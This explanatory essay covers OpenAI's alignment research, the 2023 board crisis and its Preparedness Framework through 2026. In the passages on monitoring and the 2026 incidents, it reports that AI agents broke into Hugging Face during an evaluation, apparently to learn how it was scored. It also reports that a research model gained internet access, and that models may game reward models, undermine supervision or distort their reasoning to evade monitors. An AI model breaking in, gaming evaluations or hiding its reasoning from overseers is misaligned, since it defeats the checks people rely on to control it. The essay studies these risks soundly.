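Researchers have since largely moved from studying single neurons to studying "features", patterns of activity that can spread across many neurons, and have trained specialised models to describe them. But by September 2026 they were still far from a complete explanation. Pachocki compared the field to neuroscience, in which researchers can understand many small mechanisms but not describe what the whole system is doing.

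### Rewarding each step of reasoning

The second study, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), examined whether people should judge a model's reasoning or only its answers. It compared two ways of training a reward model, the model that scores another model's work. Outcome supervision trains the reward model only on whether each solution reached the right final answer, while process supervision trains it on people's judgments of the individual steps.

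The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition-style maths problems, one step per line. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. To make better use of the labellers' time, the researchers mostly gave them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, this selection method made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The final dataset had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

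The process-trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results:

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a solution has ten steps and the reward model gives each a 95% chance of being right, the solution's score is about 0.60. If the chance for one step drops to 10%, the score falls to about 0.06. One bad step is therefore enough to give the whole solution a low score, as it should be in mathematics.

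GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH test, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The researchers also tried choosing the most common answer. They then repeated the comparison with 100 solutions per problem on recent science and maths exams that could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

| How the solution was chosen | Correct on MATH subset | Correct on recent exams |
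|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that the main comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions. They therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process-trained model in place of human labellers, and process supervision still performed clearly better.

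OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented this result as good news for alignment. Safety methods often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax, but process supervision, which OpenAI considered the safer method, also got better results. OpenAI wrote that the method directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse.

The experiment did not test that claim, because the researchers trained only the reward model and deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. They showed that step-by-step marking produces a better reward model, but not that it makes the model writing the solutions behave better. The labellers could also follow the mathematics and see the correct final answers. Breaking a problem into steps may let people check longer arguments than they otherwise could, but somebody still has to understand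 each step. The reward model sometimes missed errors. In a probability problem about swapping coloured balls, it accepted a solution that counted only half the favourable outcomes.

Research on process supervision continues. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), researchers trained the model that writes the solutions itself. A small model rewarded for its steps got 63.7% of a set of school maths problems right, against 53.8% when rewarded only for the final answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines the two kinds of feedback, and its reward model slightly outperformed one that had used much more step-by-step data. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a model in training can learn to game a reward model that judges its steps, a problem that matters more for safety. The paper replaces this judge with fixed program checks,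 but few tasks outside mathematics and code have steps that a program can check.

OpenAI has largely reversed its 2023 position for its most capable models. Pachocki wrote that since developing its first reasoning models, the company has tried to reward only the results of a model's written reasoning, not the reasoning itself. If training never punishes a model for writing down a bad plan, the model has no direct incentive to hide one, and monitors can read the reasoning for warning signs. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, describes such monitors running on the company's largest reinforcement learning runs.

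The two positions are partly compatible, because marking an algebra step as wrong is different from penalizing a model when its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. But the 2023 paper called process supervision "inherently safer", and OpenAI now thinks that supervising a model's reasoning could destroy OpenAI's best way of checking the model.

Pachocki gave three reasons why that check is also getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

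### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

The Superalignment team's December paper addressed the central problem more directly. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superintelligence, so Burns and colleagues used a small model to supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers for a task, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct answers to measure the best it could do.

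The large model might just learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. But it already knows a great deal from its original training, so the weak labels might be enough to show it which task to do, and it could then do that task better than its supervisor. The researchers measured this with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result with weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{strong model's ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

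Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak supervisor's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points between them, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. If it copied the supervisor perfectly, errors included, it would also get 60%, and its PGR would be zero.

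On 22 sets of language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering common-sense questions, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. The largest student recovered about 25% when trained by the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when the team also rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2.

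The results were much worse on the task closest to alignment, which was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The reward model does this job in human feedback training. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. The team reached 30–40% only by also stopping the training at the best moment, which it found by looking at correct answers that nobody would have when supervising a superintelligence.

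The paper also tested the idea behind Leike's reply by having each model supervise a slightly larger one, instead of having a small model supervise a very large one. This worked well for chess puzzles, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences. This preliminary result, from a simple version of the idea, suggests that aligning models one step at a time will not automatically make the overall problem easier.

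Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their experiment may be easier than the real problem:

- A superintelligence will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could easily learn to imitate human mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small models.
- The large models had probably seen people do similar tasks in their training data. A superintelligence's most important abilities may go beyond anything people have written down, and could be harder to bring out.

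Also, as far as anyone knows, none of the student models was trying to undermine its supervisor, whereas OpenAI had warned in its July announcement that future models might detect and undermine supervision during training. Rewarding a model for trusting its own judgement over its supervisor's helps when the model is simply better informed, but could be dangerous if the model has different aims.

OpenAI offered $10 million through its *Superalignment Fast Grants* to get more researchers working on such problems. The topics included weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) and ways for AI to help people supervise other AI. In a talk shortly before the paper came out, Burns (2023) had mentioned more than $2 million in prizes, but OpenAI moved that money into the grants.

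Later work has partly explained why the method helps. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) derives a relationship in which the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor roughly equals how much the two disagree. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) lists questions still open a year after the experiment, including how a strong model can learn reliably from noisy labels and whether several specialised weak models could supervise it together. Burns and colleagues had written that trusting such methods would require understanding thoroughly when and why they work. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that the field still had no satisfactory theory of generalisation and was unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

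### The compute pledge and the end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

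Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune, 2024) that the team never received anything close to that amount. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told him that it got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. Most of them said the problem got worse after the board crisis in November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman, though one said it had existed from the start. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

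It's harder to say what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The announcement had also dedicated the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and said many teams would contribute. On the most generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise without giving this team most of the computing power, and it had three more years to keep it. But on that reading, the pledge placed almost no limit on what the company did in the meantime.

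The promise was also smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing power "secured to date". If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 total would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. That could still support a great deal of research, which makes the refusals harder to defend.

Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by promising rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn described this as a shift from working out in advance how to make much stronger models safe to testing models under development. Testing current models is necessary, but OpenAI had created the Superalignment team because it expected current methods to fail on superintelligence.

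### OpenAI's automated researcher in 2026

OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher after it disbanded the team. In October 2025 Altman set a target of an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

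The post gives good evidence that AI agents were doing a lot of work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure measures how much the agents ran, and eWeek cautioned that it does not mean the agents could replace three researchers. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

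In 2023 the automated researcher was meant to work on alignment. The 2026 version is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment, and OpenAI argues that a system able to do one can also do the other. OpenAI may be right, but the same system would also speed up the development of models that need aligning. How much it improves safety will depend on how OpenAI divides its work between the two. The 20% pledge was supposed to help settle that division, but the September post sets no such share.

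OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that alignment might not keep pace with capability. In his essay, published the same day, Pachocki described weaknesses in the two main ways developers train models to behave well. The first is to reward good behaviour directly, but what the model learns may not carry over to new situations. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents refrained from manipulating people, as OpenAI had taught them, but did other things that clearly went against the spirit of their training. The second is to build on the good behaviour a model picks up from its original training data, but heavy training on very hard goals can teach such a model to distort its apparently decent reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

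The old objection to the Superalignment plan has therefore become a practical problem. OpenAI wants an automated researcher to help solve alignment, but would have to check it with monitoring that Pachocki says is becoming less reliable. He hopes better monitors, including some with direct access to a model's internal activity, can make up for the lost reliability.

The timing doesn't fit the original goal either, because the four years end in July 2027, eight months before OpenAI expects to have its automated researcher. The company could still build the researcher early or solve the problem another way. Its 2023 test for success was convincing the machine learning and safety community, but its chief scientist was not yet convinced as of September 2026.

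## Who at OpenAI could stop a release or remove the chief executive

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board formally had the final say over whether to build and release a powerful model that had not been shown to be safe, because it could dismiss the chief executive. But a dismissal lasts only if enough employees and investors accept it, and in November 2023 they refused to.

### Five days in November

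The board announced Altman's removal on 17 November in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023). The directors wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", they concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job, and that they had lost confidence in him. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

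That left four directors. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. The four gave no example of anything Altman had hidden or misrepresented, and did not say whether the trouble concerned safety, money or something else. Even Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

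*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati spent her two days as interim chief executive trying to get Altman and Brockman reinstated. The board replaced her on 19 November with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, also signed.

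In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever recalled that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, on the weekend after the chief executive's removal. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and the other directors were more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

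Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is defensible in principle, because the board's duty was to humanity and not to the company's survival. But in practice the board could not have shut the work down, because most of the staff would have continued it at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit had no authority.

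On 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, published on 29 November, set out the new arrangements. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened. Microsoft, which had never had a vote on the board, gained a non-voting observer.

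### Why the board removed Altman

The board removed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, according to a review summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired for the review, conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. Many people had guessed at the time that the directors feared a dangerous new model, but the summary said the decision did not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors.

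WilmerHale concluded that the directors had described their reasons accurately and acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, which is hard to reconcile with a "deliberative review process". OpenAI released only a summary of the review, and the two directors who oversaw it, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

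Sutskever's deposition is the most detailed account of the case against Altman. At the request of the outside directors, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent the memo to the outside directors as a disappearing email, but not to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

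The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and some of its claims repeated what she had heard from other people, such as why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he previously ran. Sutskever testified that it hadn't occurred to him to check these claims with the people involved. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

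In April 2026 The New Yorker's Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Semafor's summary of their findings, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors had taken the memos as proof that they could not trust Altman with a technology on which humanity's future might depend.

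The following month, several of the people involved testified before a jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, which he had co-founded, of abandoning its charitable purpose. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Toner said the board had no single cause for its decision and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley also testified about the decision. Sutskever confirmed what he had written and said he had signed the staff letter to try to save the company. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest.

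These accounts are not independent. Toner said Sutskever's approach to her had been a starting point for the decision, and Sutskever had relied on Murati, so Murati's own testimony matters most. She said Altman had sometimes deceived her, and that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". She now runs a competing company, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to stay because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without him. That makes her more credible than someone who had been trying to remove him.

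Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about not being told before ChatGPT's release. Her testimony fits the complaint about oversight, although she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

One episode links the dispute about honesty to safety. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Sutskever's memo covers what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, though he admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. WilmerHale may well be right that no particular product frightened the directors, but a board can't do much to oversee safety if it can't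 trust what its chief executive says about safety reviews.

The directors were probably truthful about why they acted. It's much less clear that they had to act so suddenly, and their position would have been stronger if they had checked the memo and given employees examples. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle either question. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, and Musk's suit did not include a claim about Altman's dismissal.

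### The Preparedness Framework

Three weeks before it removed Altman, OpenAI announced work on a more routine way to stop a dangerous model. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), written for the British government's AI Safety Summit, introduced a Preparedness team to track catastrophic risks. The existing Deployment Safety Board judged only releases, beginning with GPT-4, but the new rules would also cover training.

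Anthropic had called its rules a "responsible scaling policy". OpenAI avoided the term because a model can become much more capable without becoming much larger, for example through better algorithms.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The framework covers risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Under it, OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. OpenAI called the thresholds speculative and expected to revise them.

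| Area | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Can develop valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help | Can do so for all software, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat | Gives anyone such help, or helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat |
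| Persuasion | As persuasive as someone who can sway a whole country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Autonomy | Can do open-ended research tasks that bring AI closer to improving itself | Can survive and copy itself unaided, escape OpenAI's security, or do AI research without people |

Each area gets two scores. The pre-mitigation score measures what a model can do without safeguards. Testers use the best prompts they have and also train versions of the model for the misuse in question. The Alignment Research Center had no such version when it tested GPT-4, so this was an improvement. OpenAI would repeat the tests during training, including whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. The post-mitigation score comes from running the same tests with safeguards in place.

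OpenAI could release a model only if every post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if every score was high or below. A model with a high pre-mitigation score could still be released if safeguards, or limiting access to trusted users, brought the score down to medium or below. Someone who stole the model could remove these protections, so OpenAI also promised tighter security for any model with a high pre-mitigation score.

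### Who makes the decision

One example in the Preparedness Framework shows how the process should work. The Preparedness team finds a better way of prompting a model and now forecasts that the next model will reach the critical level of cybersecurity risk within six months. It asks the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across OpenAI, for an urgent review. The group agrees with the forecast and recommends safeguards. The chief executive accepts the advice, so OpenAI may not continue training the model until those safeguards would bring the risk down to high. The board receives the documents and lets the decision stand.

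If the advisory group recommends stopping and the chief executive wants to continue, training continues unless the board reverses the decision, because the group can only advise. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and its chair. They can also make decisions without consulting the group, so it cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

The framework fixed one problem from November. The board would automatically receive the Preparedness team's monthly reports and records of decisions, so it would depend less on what the chief executive chose to tell it. The chief executive could still influence the information, since his appointees would assess the evidence. Outside auditors would check the results, but the advisory group, OpenAI's leaders or the board would decide when. OpenAI was not sure it could find such auditors, and in its example it assumed that "qualified and effective auditors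 can be found".

The board's power to reverse a decision is harder to assess. Employees who threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal might not do so over a delayed product, so the board could probably block a release more easily than it could replace a chief executive. But if the chief executive refused to comply, the board's last resort would be to dismiss him, which it had tried in November 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board safety committee explicit authority to delay releases, but enforcing a delay would still depend on the board's ability to dismiss a chief executive who refused to comply.

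Safety researchers mostly welcomed the beta Preparedness Framework. Zach Stein-Perlman called it "a good day for AI safety" in a LessWrong post, also shared as audio (Stein-Perlman, 2023, *OpenAI*), and expected to be happy with the finished version. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that it had exceeded his expectations, but was vague in several places and would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit. He also thought the "critical" thresholds and the "high" threshold for autonomy were set too high.

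Mowshowitz's worry about thresholds is especially serious for autonomy. Under the framework, a model reaches the critical level for autonomy once it can escape OpenAI's security or do AI research entirely by itself. By the time testers confirm either ability, it may be too late to contain the model. OpenAI planned to forecast risks and prepare safeguards before a model reached the threshold. The framework therefore depends on forecasting dangerous abilities, which OpenAI had not shown it could do for GPT-4.

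### The 2025 revision and the tests of 2026

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and it now has only two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High cannot be released until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and one that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. The beta had required a specific score after safeguards. The new wording is more flexible, but it is harder for an outsider to say that OpenAI has broken its own rule.

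The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and now handles it through its usage policies. Another new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This is partly reasonable, since withholding an ability that is already widely available protects few people. But the least careful developer can then lower the standard OpenAI has to meet, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions were met.

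Most of the incidents of 2026 happened before any release. The Hugging Face break-in in July took place during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a rule about which models may go on sale could not have prevented it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

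In August OpenAI found that one of its models might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The situation was close to the beta's example, except that in the example the company has six months' warning. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

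These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI can interrupt its most valuable work when its leaders want to. But both were short and self-imposed, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if the board wanted to stop and the chief executive did not.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier, so a model must now pass one review before it goes from research to use by staff and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Under the original framework, limits applied only once there was evidence that a model had reached a threshold, or a forecast that it would. Safety cases instead require the people who want to proceed to justify doing so, which is a better default when tests may miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI can also cut off a running model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
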